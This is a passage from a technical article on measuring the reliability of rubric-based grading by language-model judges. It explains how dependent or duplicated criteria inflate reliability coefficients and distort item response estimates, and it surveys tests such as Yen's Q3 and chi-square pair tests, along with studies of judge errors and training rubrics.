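The same error appears in item response models. Fisher information adds up over criteria, so a copied criterion counts twice. If five criteria each have a discrimination of 1, and responses at some level of quality meet each one half the time, then each criterion contributes 0.25 units of information at that level. The total is 1.25 and the standard error is 0.89. Including each criterion twice raises the total to 2.5 and shrinks the standard error by a factor of √2, to 0.63, although the judge has learned nothing new about the response.

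Copying every verdict squares the likelihood, which makes its peak sharper but leaves it in the same place, so the estimate of quality stays the same. The overstated precision is hard to notice because the estimates themselves look normal.

When only some criteria have near-copies, the estimate also shifts toward the response's performance on those criteria. If the near-copies are about clarity, a response to the medicine question that is very clear but gives the wrong dose would receive too high an estimate, with too small a standard error.

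One can also compute a reliability from the standard errors, by dividing the variance of quality by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If quality has variance 1 and the information is the same at every level, the five criteria give 1 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.56. Copying them gives 1 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.71, the same value as ten distinct criteria. This calculation has several versions. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026), an analysis of 889 datasets, finds that the version based on Bayesian estimates of ability gives a higher value than the version based on likelihood alone for essentially every real test. Two published reliabilities may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the rubric.

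Understated standard errors matter most when people use them to make decisions. Li (2009), in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis*, gives the example of adaptive tests that stop once the standard error is small enough, which happens too early if the questions are dependent. A grading program would have the same problem if it stopped applying criteria once its estimate of a response's quality seemed precise enough. Li corrects the standard error with a variance ratio borrowed from survey sampling, one of several remedies that a later section describes.

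Dependence can also widen the spread of ability estimates. In *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, Baghaei analysed the same test twice, once with each question scored separately and once with related questions summed into graded items. Examinees' estimated abilities covered a wider range when questions were scored separately. The two sets of estimates were almost linearly related, so rescaling could remove most of the difference. But the reliability from separate scoring was still artificially high, and examinees near a pass mark could still end up on the wrong side of it.

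### When discrimination rises and when it falls

These calculations kept the discriminations at their true values. In practice, a program estimates them from the same verdicts, and dependence biases them too.

Three criteria are enough to show the direction of the bias. A model with a single latent quality explains the correlation between two criteria as the product of their *loadings*, where a loading is a criterion's correlation with quality. For criteria 1, 2 and 3, the squared loading of the first must be

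$$\lambda_1^2 = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{13}}{r_{23}}$$

and the discrimination is roughly $1.7\,\lambda / \sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$. (The correlations here are between the continuous variables that the model places behind the yes-or-no verdicts.) Suppose quality alone would make every pair correlate at 0.2, but local dependence changes the correlation between criteria 1 and 2:

| Relation between criteria 1 and 2 | Their correlation | Estimated discrimination of 1 and 2 | Estimated discrimination of 3 |
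|---|---|---|---|
| Locally independent | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Overlapping | 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.50 |
| Competing | 0.1 | 0.57 | 1.39 |

When criteria 1 and 2 overlap, the model can represent what they share only as quality. Their estimated discriminations double, and criterion 3's falls by about 40%, even though criterion 3 itself has not changed. In effect, the latent variable shifts toward what the overlapping pair has in common. If the two criteria compete instead, the bias is in the opposite direction.

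Discrimination can also fall across a whole testlet. Suppose that meeting a readability criterion depends on both quality and clarity. Among equally clear responses, the pass rate might rise steeply with quality, with a discrimination of 2. A model that leaves clarity out averages over clear and unclear responses, which flattens the curve. If clarity matters as much to the criterion as quality does and varies as widely, the discrimination falls to about 1.3. In a simulation that generates data with a separate clarity variable, the estimated discriminations can therefore be lower than the values used to generate the data, even though the flatter curve correctly describes how the verdict relates to quality alone.

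When a rubric has many small testlets, no single testlet can shift the latent variable far, so flattening should be the main effect. One large block of near-duplicates, like the readability criteria, is more likely to inflate values.

In real questionnaires, the inflation can be modest or negligible. *Game Addiction Scale Assessment Through a Nationally Representative Sample* analyzed young men's answers to a short questionnaire on gaming. Two of its items, on how much gaming dominates a person's thoughts and on needing to play for longer, showed slight local dependence. Removing the second lowered the estimated discrimination of the first by 15%, from 1.92 to 1.63, and removing the first lowered that of the second by 14%. *Towards standardized patient reported physical function outcome reporting* combined ten questionnaires, and 10% of the item pairs exceeded its threshold for dependence.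 Removing the items flagged most often barely changed the others, whose old and new discriminations correlated at more than 0.99. Unlike a rubric of six criteria, a pool of ten questionnaires probably has enough other items to keep the dependent ones from shifting the latent variable.

The bias matters because developers tend to treat high discrimination as a sign of a good item. *Item discrimination: When more is worse* warns that an item can discriminate well because it also picks up a second, unwanted trait that correlates with the intended one. Weighting items by their discrimination makes this problem worse, and the logistic model's estimate of quality depends on such a weighted sum. Near-duplicates therefore count more than once and may also receive a larger weight each time.

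### The size of the inflation in educational tests

The best-known measurements of this inflation come from reading tests. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) calculated the reliability of reading comprehension tests built from four passages. It was .86 to .88 when they treated each question as the unit and .75 to .80 when they treated each passage as the unit. They put the overestimate at 10 to 15%. Thissen and colleagues (1989) had found a similar gap for a 22-question test, with an alpha of .70 for questions and .62 for passages.

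An error of 10 to 15% in reliability matters because small differences in reliability can correspond to large differences in test length. Taking the middle of each range, reliability drops from .87 to .775, so the share of error in the scores rises from 13% to 22.5%. A test would have to be nearly twice as long to raise its reliability from .775 to .87, so question-by-question scoring overstated the evidence in these tests by a factor of roughly two.

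Wendy Yen (1993), in *Scaling Performance Assessments*, compared multiple-choice tests with Maryland's performance assessments, in which pupils in grades 3, 5 and 8 worked through connected tasks. These tasks are closer to rubric grading because several scores describe one piece of work. Yen scaled the data both question by question and with each testlet as a unit, then compared the information from the two scalings. Switching to testlets reduced the information much more where the questions were locally dependent. The ratio of testlet-level to question-level information was about a third lower for those testlets than for testlets without dependence. The mean discriminations showed a similar pattern. Losing a third of the information makes the standard error about 22% larger. In many cases, though, the two scalings gave similar parameter estimates, so Yen's results don't imply that every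 testlet needs special treatment. *Item Selection Methods for Computer Adaptive Testing With Passages* cites Yen for the two main effects of ignoring dependence, overstated precision and biased discrimination.

Improving a test can also lower its reliability coefficient. Wainer and Thissen (1998), in *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?*, discussed the 1994 SAT, which put much more emphasis on questions about reading passages than earlier versions had. They expected its measured reliability to fall, as it had for other tests that moved to larger units. Alpha may likewise fall when a rubric author improves a rubric by replacing six paraphrases of one requirement with six distinct requirements.

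These percentages do not carry over directly to rubrics. Questions about a passage share a text, whereas rubric criteria can depend on the same sentence of the response, as the two emergency criteria in the HealthBench example did. The inflation in a particular rubric could be much larger or close to zero.

### Zhu's experiment with a language model judge

Studies of language model judges have begun to report reliability coefficients, which readers may take as describing the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether they do. To be certain of the correct verdicts, Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten elements, and each answer contained a random subset of them. Zhu often replaced a missing element with a distractor, a sentence about the same subtopic that didn't state the required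 fact.

One question was about how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. The sample answer contained five of the ten elements. The judge correctly rejected a distractor that reversed the direction of heat flow, but accepted an element about an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned.

The judge was Claude Haiku 4.5. Its output was usable for 180 answers to 13 of the questions, and 4.72% of its verdicts on these were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent elements and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

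KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones. If 0.52 were read as the judge's reliability, a judge that made no mistakes would get the same mediocre score. The value follows from how Zhu built the answers. The mean correlation between the ten elements was 0.098, which gives a standardized alpha of 0.52.

The judge's errors had two opposing effects on KR-20. Random errors weaken the correlations between elements and so lower the coefficient, but the judge's errors clustered, which brought it back up. Zhu introduced errors into the correct verdicts at the judge's measured rates, but independently of one another. The mean KR-20 over 2,000 such simulations was 0.470, and only 1.7% of them reached the judge's actual value.

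The errors clustered both by checklist element and by answer. Some elements were much harder to judge than others, and five of the 130 accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. When Zhu gave each element its own error rate but kept the errors otherwise independent, KR-20 averaged 0.482, so differences in difficulty explain only about a quarter of the gap between 0.470 and 0.522. The rest came from errors that occurred together in the same answers. If a judge is lenient on several elements of one answer, that answer's total rises, and KR-20 counts the rise as a real difference between answers. Halo is one possible cause, though Zhu's data don't identify the actual one.

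The near-perfect match between the two coefficients was therefore partly luck. With only 13 questions, the 95% interval for their difference ran from −0.073 to +0.074, so the data are consistent with a real difference of 0.05 in either direction.

Zhu then simulated sets of 210 answers, varying how much the answers within a set differed in quality. Each answer had its own probability of containing any given element, drawn from a range centred on 0.5. The width of that range is the *spread*. At a spread of 0, every answer has a probability of 0.5, and at 0.8 the probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the mean KR-20 at three of the error rates.

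| Spread of answer quality | No judge errors | 4.72% errors | 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 0.2 | 0.111 | 0.098 | 0.068 |
| 0.4 | 0.366 | 0.317 | 0.174 |
| 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.522 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.679 | 0.457 |

At the judge's actual error rate, the coefficient ranges from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on which answers are graded. Raising the error rate from zero to 5% changes the coefficient by only about 0.04, even at the widest spread of answers. A judge with a 20% error rate grading varied answers gets a higher coefficient than an error-free judge grading fairly similar ones.

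Two other statistics that people might mistake for the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision were no better as measures of it. With a pass mark of five elements, the judge's decision was correct for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.600 for the judge and 0.543 for the error-free verdicts. The Livingston–Lewis estimate treats the ten elements as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often a pass would still be a pass with a different sample. It was 0.812 for the judge and 0.781 for the error-free verdicts. This estimate is useful for evaluating a checklist, but it is weak evidence of whether the judge applied this one correctly.

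Zhu used one judge and artificial answers in which the same sentences recur word for word, so the error rate is probably lower than it would be on realistic rubrics. The main result doesn't depend on that rate. KR-20 has no term for the judge, and such a term can't be estimated from one judge with one prompt, however much data is collected.

### What the coefficient says about a judge

Two extreme examples show how far a judge's alpha can be from its accuracy. One judge flips a coin for each response and marks either every criterion as met or every criterion as unmet. Its verdicts agree perfectly, so KR-20 is 1, but they contain no information about the responses. The other judge makes no mistakes, but its KR-20 is about 0 because the responses it grades are all equally good and differ only by chance in which criteria they meet.

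The coin-flipping judge is an extreme case of halo. In classical test theory, an error that raters make consistently doesn't count as measurement error. Lee and Harris class rater bias among the threats to validity, which are rarely included in estimates of reliability. Alpha can't detect a judge's halo, and it usually rises as the halo gets worse.

A high alpha means that the verdicts rank a particular set of responses consistently across criteria, for whatever reason. The judge may still be inaccurate or fail to distinguish the criteria, and a judge with a low alpha isn't necessarily poor. Comparing the alphas of several judges on the same responses, as Feuer and colleagues did, removes the effect of the response set. However, Zhu points out that even this comparison may not rank judges by accuracy, since clustered errors can raise a worse judge's alpha.

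Fixed thresholds are harder to defend. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi et al., 2026) treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to serve as a judge. The study varied the judge's prompt, which does provide information about the judge. But the reliability coefficient also depends on how much the responses differ in quality, so a capable judge could fall below 0.7 on a set of similar responses. Such sets are common in reinforcement learning, where one policy produces all the rollouts in a group.

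Learning about the judge itself requires correct verdicts for at least some responses, or several versions of the prompt. Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects each criterion. Zhu also recommends reporting any reliability coefficient together with the same coefficient computed from the correct verdicts and the spread of the responses. In Zhu's experiment, the error rates were far more useful than KR-20 because they revealed the judge's leniency and the elements that needed rewriting.

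### Computing reliability from testlets

The usual remedy for inflated reliability is to add up the verdicts within each testlet and compute alpha from the testlet totals instead of the separate verdicts. Agreement within a testlet then no longer counts as evidence of reliability. Sireci and colleagues applied this remedy to reading passages.

In the example with copied criteria, each criterion and its copy form a testlet. The five testlet totals correlate at 0.2, and alpha returns to 0.56. By contrast, grouping ten distinct criteria into five pairs leaves alpha at 0.71, because the pair totals correlate at 0.33. With testlets of equal size, a drop in alpha after grouping is therefore a sign of dependence within them. *On the Inappropriateness of Using Items to Calculate Total Scale Score Reliability* reports that in psychological questionnaires with several subscales, alpha computed from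 items is often larger than alpha computed from subscale totals, and that the two can differ substantially.

Alpha can be too low when testlets differ in size, because the formula assumes that each unit contributes equally to the total. The medicine rubric has one testlet of four criteria and two single criteria. Alpha for these three units is 0.32, well below the true 0.43. A better estimate is the mean covariance between criteria in different testlets, multiplied by $K^2$ and divided by the variance of the total. For this rubric, that is 36 × 0.2 / 16.8 = 0.43. This estimate still assumes that all the criteria reflect quality equally well.

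Many benchmarks have a different rubric for every prompt, so there is no obvious set of criteria to correlate across prompts. Zhu dealt with this by treating elements in the same position on different checklists as one item. This worked because the positions had no special meaning and the elements were about equally common. Authors of real rubrics may put the most important criterion first, so computing reliability separately for each prompt with enough responses would be safer.

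Confidence intervals also need to account for dependence. Zhu's judge made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 3.7% to 5.7%. Zhu instead used a cluster bootstrap, which draws 13 questions at random with replacement, keeps every answer and verdict belonging to each question drawn, and recomputes the error rate. Across 2,000 such draws, the middle 95% of error rates ran from 2.6% to 6.9%, a range more than twice as wide. The 1,800 verdicts therefore estimated the error rate less precisely than 400 independent verdicts would.

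The cluster bootstrap doesn't require anyone to decide which criteria form a testlet, because it keeps all the verdicts on a response together in every draw. It can also give an interval for a benchmark score, with prompts as the clusters, or for the difference between two models that answered the same prompts. But it needs a reasonable number of clusters. With 13, the interval is only a rough estimate, and adding criteria to each checklist would do little to improve it.

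## Statistical tests for dependent criteria

A high alpha can come from real differences in quality or from near-duplicate criteria, and the coefficient alone can't distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires estimating the quality of each response, then checking whether pairs of verdicts agree more or less than that estimate predicts. Psychometricians have several tests for this, but they developed them mostly for exams and questionnaires with hundreds of respondents, and a single rubric rarely yields that much data.

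### Computing Q3

The best-known statistic is Q3, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit an item response model to the verdicts. This gives each criterion its parameters and each response $i$ an estimated quality $\hat z_i$.
2. Subtract the model's probability from each verdict, which leaves the residual $d_{ij} = G_{ij} - P_j(\hat z_i)$.
3. For each pair of criteria, correlate the two sets of residuals across responses. That correlation is the pair's Q3.

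Suppose the model gives a response a probability of 0.7 of using plain language and 0.6 of avoiding jargon. The residuals are 0.3 and 0.4 if the response meets both criteria, and −0.7 and −0.6 if it meets neither. Q3 is positive when the two residuals tend to have the same sign across many responses, and negative when they tend to have opposite signs, as with competing criteria.

One might expect Q3 to average zero when the verdicts are locally independent. In fact it averages slightly less, because the quality estimate comes from the same verdicts. In the Rasch model, the maximum likelihood estimate of quality is the level at which the expected number of criteria met equals the actual number. The residuals of each response therefore add up to zero, so a positive residual on one criterion forces negative ones elsewhere. If the $K$ residuals have variance $v$ and average covariance $c$, the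 variance of their sum is

$$Kv + K(K-1)c = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The expected Q3 is −0.2 for the six criteria of the medicine rubric, and it gets closer to zero as the number of criteria grows. *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* reports a mean Q3 of −0.016 for a 55-item questionnaire for women with breast cancer, close to the −0.019 that the formula gives.

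### Why fixed cut-offs fail

Researchers most often flag a pair when its Q3 exceeds 0.2. Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.7 in published work, often with no source cited. No fixed value can suit every test, because the expected Q3 depends on the number of items. A cut-off of 0.2 is most lenient for short rubrics. It is 0.4 above the expected value for the medicine rubric, but only 0.22 above it for the 55-item questionnaire.

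This can change the conclusion. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version* tested a translated checklist on nicotine dependence and accepted its highest Q3, 0.196, as just below the threshold. The checklist has ten items, so the expected value is about −0.11, and the highest Q3 is about 0.31 above it. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, a survey of chiropractors, cited Yen's approximation of −1/(K − 1) and then accepted values from −0.37 to 0.26 as showing no violation.

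Christensen and colleagues recommend comparing each Q3 value with the average of all the observed values. In their simulations, a Q3 value more than 0.2 above the average usually indicated dependence, and independent items were unlikely to have a value more than 0.3 above it. By that standard, the two nicotine items are probably dependent.

Even this rule is approximate, because the spread of Q3 under independence also depends on the amount of data. Christensen and colleagues simulated tests of 10 to 20 items with 200 to 1,000 respondents and no dependence, drawing 10,000 data sets for each of 204 combinations of conditions. The largest Q3 in a data set tended to be higher with more items and with fewer respondents. The number of items matters partly because ten items form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so at least one pair is more likely to look dependent by chance.

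They therefore propose a *parametric bootstrap*. The analyst simulates many data sets from the fitted model, in which local independence holds by construction, and runs the whole analysis on each one. If the largest Q3 in the real data exceeds the largest Q3 in 95% of the simulated data sets, chance is unlikely to explain it.

Their example uses teachers' ratings of 566 Danish schoolchildren on nine items about hyperactivity. Q3 was 0.34 for "blurts out answers" and "difficulty awaiting turn", and 0.26 for "leaves seat" and "runs about or climbs excessively". The average Q3 was −0.12, as the formula predicts for nine items. The largest Q3 exceeded 0.19 in only 5% of 10,000 simulated data sets and 0.24 in only 1%, so the values for both pairs are unusually high.

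For a pair chosen before looking at the data, the 5% critical value was much lower, about 0.06. An author who suspects from the wording that two criteria overlap can therefore detect much weaker dependence by testing that pair alone than by searching all the pairs for the largest value.

A high Q3 between two items doesn't mean that one of them is unnecessary. In the breast cancer questionnaire, numbness at rest and numbness during activity had a Q3 about 0.7 above the average, but a content review found that they were distinct symptoms, which is a good reason to keep both items.

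### Testing a two-by-two table

Chen and Thissen (1997) distinguished surface from underlying dependence and also proposed two tests that use counts instead of residuals. For each pair of criteria, the tests use the number of responses that meet both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The fitted model gives an expected value for each of these four counts. The expected number that meet both is the product of the two pass rates at each level of quality, averaged over the distribution of quality and multiplied by the number of responses.

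In the earlier example with good and poor responses, under local independence, 41% of responses meet both criteria, 41% meet neither, 9% meet only the first and 9% meet only the second. The table shows made-up counts for 200 responses, with the expected counts in parentheses.

| | Avoids jargon | Doesn't avoid jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Uses plain language | 90 (82) | 10 (18) |
| Doesn't use plain language | 10 (18) | 90 (82) |

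The first statistic, $X^2$, is the sum over the four cells of the squared difference between the observed count $O$ and the expected count $E$, divided by $E$:

$$X^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E} = \frac{8^2}{82} + \frac{8^2}{18} + \frac{8^2}{18} + \frac{8^2}{82} = 8.7$$

The second, $G^2 = 2\sum O \ln(O/E)$, is 10.0. Chen and Thissen found that in simulations without dependence, both statistics closely followed a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Both tests therefore reject local independence.

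In an ordinary chi-square test of independence, the expected count would be 50 responses in every cell and the chi-square statistic would be 128. Most of that association comes from quality. The correlation between the two verdicts is 0.80, and quality alone would produce 0.64.

Unlike the previous two statistics, the log-odds ratio shows whether the verdicts agree too often or too rarely. It is ln(90 × 90 / (10 × 10)) = 4.39 in the data and 3.03 in the expected table. Dividing the difference by its standard error of 0.47 gives 2.9, and the positive sign means the verdicts agree more often than expected from quality.

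The result depends heavily on the number of responses. With the same proportions but only 48 responses, $X^2$ would be 2.1, and reaching 3.84 would take about 89. Tristan (2002), in *Chi-Square Local Independence Meets the Rasch Model*, works through a table of 100 cases where the chi-square is 3.74 and the p-value .053, so even 100 cases can give an inconclusive result.

Balázs and De Boeck, in *Detecting local item dependence stemming from minor dimensions*, compared tests for small samples with few items. One of them, a modified Mantel–Haenszel test, needs no estimate of quality. It groups responses by their *rest score*, the number of criteria met, leaving out one of the two under test. Within each group, it compares how many responses meet both criteria with how many would if the verdicts were independent, then adds up the differences across groups. In their simulations, this test was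 best at deciding whether a pair was dependent, while Q3 and the standardised log-odds difference were best at ranking pairs from most to least dependent. All the simulated data followed the Rasch model, in which every criterion has the same discrimination, so the rest score was a fair stand-in for quality. It would be a poorer one for a rubric whose criteria vary widely in discrimination.

### Score tests and bifactor comparisons

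One could also add a dependence parameter for a pair of criteria to the item response model and see whether the fit improves. A rubric of 12 criteria has 66 pairs, so testing them all would mean refitting the model 66 times. A *score test* avoids this by using only the model without dependence and measuring the slope of the log-likelihood when the new parameter is zero. If the verdicts are independent, the squared slope divided by the variance of the slope again follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

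The test requires an assumption about how the dependence works, and *Identifying local dependence with a score test statistic* compares two versions. In the surface dependence version, the answer to the first item shifts the difficulty of the second. In the underlying dependence version, the two items share a hidden variable besides the main trait. Both mechanisms can produce the same two-by-two table, so a significant result from either version is probably better evidence of dependence between the items than of its cause.

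A test statistic also depends on both the strength of the dependence and the amount of data. *The Expected Parameter Change (EPC) for Local Dependence Assessment* (2018) addresses this for latent class models, which sort respondents into a few hidden groups instead of placing them on a scale. The expected parameter change estimates the value the dependence parameter would take if the model included it, so it gives the size and direction of the dependence.

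Testing pairs is an inefficient way to find a block such as the four readability criteria, whose dependence is spread over six pairs. A better test fits two models to the whole rubric. The first has only latent quality, and the second, a *bifactor* model, adds a hidden variable for each testlet. For the medicine rubric, the second model has four extra parameters, one for each readability criterion. Under the usual rule, twice the gain in log-likelihood would have to exceed 9.49 to be significant at the 5% level.

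That rule isn't quite valid here, because if the four extra parameters are all zero, the readability variable disappears from the model, and the standard theory doesn't cover that case. Simulating data from the one-factor model and fitting both models to each data set gives a more trustworthy threshold. The analyst should also decide on the testlets before looking at the residuals. Otherwise the larger model will almost always seem to fit better, because the analyst has chosen its groups to match the noise.

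### Why rubrics are hard to test

Hundreds or thousands of people answer the same exam questions, but most rubrics apply to a single prompt, so a pair of criteria has verdicts only for the responses to that prompt. In reinforcement learning, those responses may be a single group of rollouts. Yazdani and colleagues, for example, trained with eight rollouts per prompt.

Eight responses are far too few to estimate a correlation reliably. By the usual approximation, which Balázs and De Boeck apply to Q3, Fisher's transformation of a correlation has a variance of $1/(N-3)$ under independence. With eight responses, any correlation between about −0.70 and 0.70 is compatible with independence. With 48 responses, the range is −0.28 to 0.28, and about one independent pair in six would exceed the common cut-off of 0.2 in absolute value.

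Many pairs also provide no evidence, because a criterion's verdicts can't correlate with anything if every rollout in a group meets it. Across four datasets and three policies, Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict on all rollouts in a group. In a rubric of ten criteria, a share of 60% leaves four criteria that vary, so only 6 of the 45 pairs can be tested, and a share of 80% leaves one pair.

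The obvious remedy is to sample more responses to each prompt. Adding responses from other models would also make more criteria vary, but the results might not apply to the policy being trained, since two criteria can be strongly dependent in one model's responses and nearly independent in another's. Another option is to pool data from many prompts to learn which kinds of pairs tend to be dependent, instead of testing individual pairs.

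### Dependence in training rubrics

Yazdani and colleagues used both remedies in the most thorough check so far of local independence in rubrics. They had GPT-5.5 judge 48 rollouts for each prompt in four datasets, with a separate call for each criterion. The datasets were Medical and Science, which have automatically generated rubrics; RaR Science, from the *Rubrics as Rewards* study; and RubricBench, which has human-written rubrics.

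One study fitted a separate item response model for each prompt, with a difficulty and a discrimination for each criterion. It then computed a modified version of Q3, the correlation between two criteria's residuals, in which each rollout's quality is estimated from only the other $K-2$ verdicts. The residuals no longer have to add up to zero, so the negative bias disappears, but a positive bias replaces it. This happens because the estimate is imprecise, and a rollout that is better than its estimate will tend to do better than expected on both criteria.

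Yazdani and colleagues measured this bias with a parametric bootstrap. For each prompt, they drew ten sets of verdicts from the fitted model, which assumes local independence, and analyzed them in the same way as the real verdicts. The average Q3 was 0.061 in the simulated verdicts and 0.045 in the real ones, so the positive average in the real verdicts is not by itself a sign of dependence.

They flagged a pair if the absolute value of its Q3 exceeded the 95th percentile in the simulations, so that 5% of independent pairs would be flagged by chance. A flagged pair is *redundant* if its Q3 is positive and *deficient* if its Q3 is negative.

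Yazdani and colleagues also calculated the share of the association between verdicts that quality explains. They measured association by *mutual information*, the number of bits of information that one verdict gives about another. The mutual information is 0.53 bits in the worked table above and 0.32 bits under the expected counts, so quality explains 60% of the association. They averaged over all pairs and used the simulations to correct for the small sample.

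| Dataset | Association explained by quality | Redundant pairs | Deficient pairs | Redundant pairs with similar text (in simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 72.8% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 23.5% (11.6%) |
| Science | 76.4% | 6.8% | 7.7% | 20.2% (12.2%) |
| RaR Science | 75.4% | 5.6% | 11.2% | 13.7% (10.3%) |
| RubricBench | 85.3% | 5.1% | 7.5% | 16.4% (10.7%) |
| Mean | 77.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% | 18.5% (11.2%) |

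Yazdani and colleagues conclude that these results support their model, since quality explains most of the association and the redundancy is concentrated among criteria with similar text. But the overall rate of flagged pairs in the same table is a reason for more caution. On average, the test flagged 14.0% of pairs (5.9% as redundant and 8.1% as deficient), nearly three times the 5% expected under local independence. In a rubric of 12 criteria that all vary, it would flag about nine of the 66 pairs instead of three.

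The deficient pairs account for much of the excess. Chance can make at most 5% of pairs deficient, even if it produces no redundant pairs, so at least three of the 8.1 points are not due to chance. Some of these criteria may compete, as completeness and brevity do. The model requires every discrimination to be positive, so it can only predict positive correlations between verdicts. If two criteria are unrelated or conflict, it will predict more agreement than there is. This may also be why the average predicted correlation (0.125) was higher than the average observed correlation (0.090).

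Among the pairs with the most similar wording (the last column of the table), 13.7% to 23.5% were redundant, compared with 10.3% to 12.2% in the simulations. For the least similar pairs, the real and simulated rates were equal, averaging 3.7%. Similar wording is therefore a useful warning sign, though most pairs with similar wording weren't flagged.

The comparison probably understates the redundancy among similar pairs. Overlap inflates the fitted discriminations used in the simulations, so the simulated verdicts reproduce part of the overlap as if it came from quality. This would help explain why similar pairs were flagged more often than others even in simulated verdicts that were independent by construction.

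The similarity measure is also crude. It counts the words two criteria share, giving more weight to rare words. "Uses plain language" and "avoids jargon" share no words, so the measure would place them among the least similar pairs. Such paraphrases can't have been very common in that group, or its redundancy rate would have exceeded the simulated rate. But a developer who searched a rubric for shared words would miss such duplicates.

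An unflagged pair may still be dependent. The two criteria in the worked table correlate at 0.80 instead of 0.64, but the chi-square test would miss them with 48 responses. Ten simulations per prompt are enough to estimate average rates over a dataset, but too few to set a reliable threshold for one pair, for which Christensen and colleagues used 10,000. The results show that dependence exists in these rubrics and roughly how common it is, but they are a weak basis for deciding which criteria to merge.

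The judge saw one criterion at a time, so the results also may not hold when a judge scores the whole rubric in a single call. Sunkavalli found about twice as much halo in that setting.

### Benchmark questions and rubric banks

The assumption seems to hold better when the items are whole benchmark questions. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fitted item response models to the answers of more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks, including the mathematics problems of GSM8K. It tested the fit with $M_2$, a statistic that compares the pass rates of single questions and of pairs with the fitted model's predictions. It then converted $M_2$ to RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom. By convention, an RMSEA below 0.05 is good and below 0.08 is acceptable. The values ranged from 0.044 on GSM8K to 0.069 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

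That makes sense, because a model writes a separate answer to each question, so an unclear sentence in one answer can't cause a failure on another. But RMSEA summarises all the pairs at once, so a few strongly dependent questions could go unnoticed. Li and colleagues also split each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 questions and fitted each separately, so two near-identical questions in different subsets would never have been compared.

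The assumption matters for their method, which ends the test once the standard error is small enough. When they tested *MetaBench*, an earlier selection of questions from the same benchmarks, its RMSEA on TruthfulQA was 0.139, which is a poor fit. Good fit on one set of benchmark questions therefore doesn't guarantee good fit on another.

Rubric studies often omit the comparable check. *CalibratedRubric* selects a small set of criteria from a large pool using a method whose guarantee depends on local independence, but it leaves Q3 to future work. It does report a bootstrap test of whether each criterion fits the item response model. The share of misfitting criteria ranged from 0.23% to 18.91% across six sets of verdicts, with the clearest sign of misfit in tasks that support financial decisions. Dependence can cause misfit, but so can a criterion that better systems fail more often.

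Q3 might not have settled whether the criteria are dependent with the data available. Two of the six sets contain verdicts on only 15 systems, and another three on only six. With six systems, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguished from chance. Even the smallest set has 254 criteria, which form more than 32,000 pairs, so many could exceed that threshold by chance. The remaining set has 1,314 outputs, but they are spread over 30 legal tasks, so each criterion applies to only about 44 of them.

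### Influences that leave no residual

All of these tests look for association that the fitted quality doesn't explain. The fitted quality is whatever the verdicts have most in common, which may not be the quality of the response. If some other influence affects every criterion, the model treats it as part of quality, so it doesn't appear in the residuals.

Halo is the clearest case. Let $h$ be the amount by which a judge likes a response more than it deserves, and suppose this shifts the verdict on every criterion as much as real quality would:

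$$P_j(z,h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(z+h-b_j)}}$$

The verdicts depend on quality $z$ and the judge's halo error $h$ only through their sum, so the model's estimate of quality is really an estimate of $z+h$. Given that sum, the verdicts are independent. If $z$ has variance 1 and $h$ has variance 0.5, a third of the variance in fitted quality is the judge's error. Yet Q3 will look the same as it would for a judge without halo, and fitted quality will explain all the association between verdicts. A preference for longer responses has the same effect if it makes the judge more lenient on every criterion.

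The figures of 72.8% to 85.3% are upper limits on how much of the association real quality explains, because they also include the effect of anything else that raised or lowered all the verdicts on a rollout together.

A large testlet can cause a similar problem, and the test may even flag the wrong pair. Suppose again that the four readability criteria in the medicine rubric correlate at 0.6 with one another and that every other pair correlates at 0.2. A model with a single latent quality can reproduce 14 of these 15 correlations almost exactly, with loadings of about 0.77 for the readability criteria and 0.26 for the other two. Its latent quality then mostly reflects readability. The only pair it gets wrong is the maximum dose and the main interaction, for which it predicts a correlation of 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.07 instead of 0.2.

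The test would then flag the two separate facts, the dose and the interaction, as dependent and miss the overlap among the four readability criteria. A rubric author who trusted it might merge the two facts and keep all four readability criteria. If the rubric had more criteria on other subjects, readability would influence the fitted quality less, and the test would begin to detect the dependence between the readability criteria.

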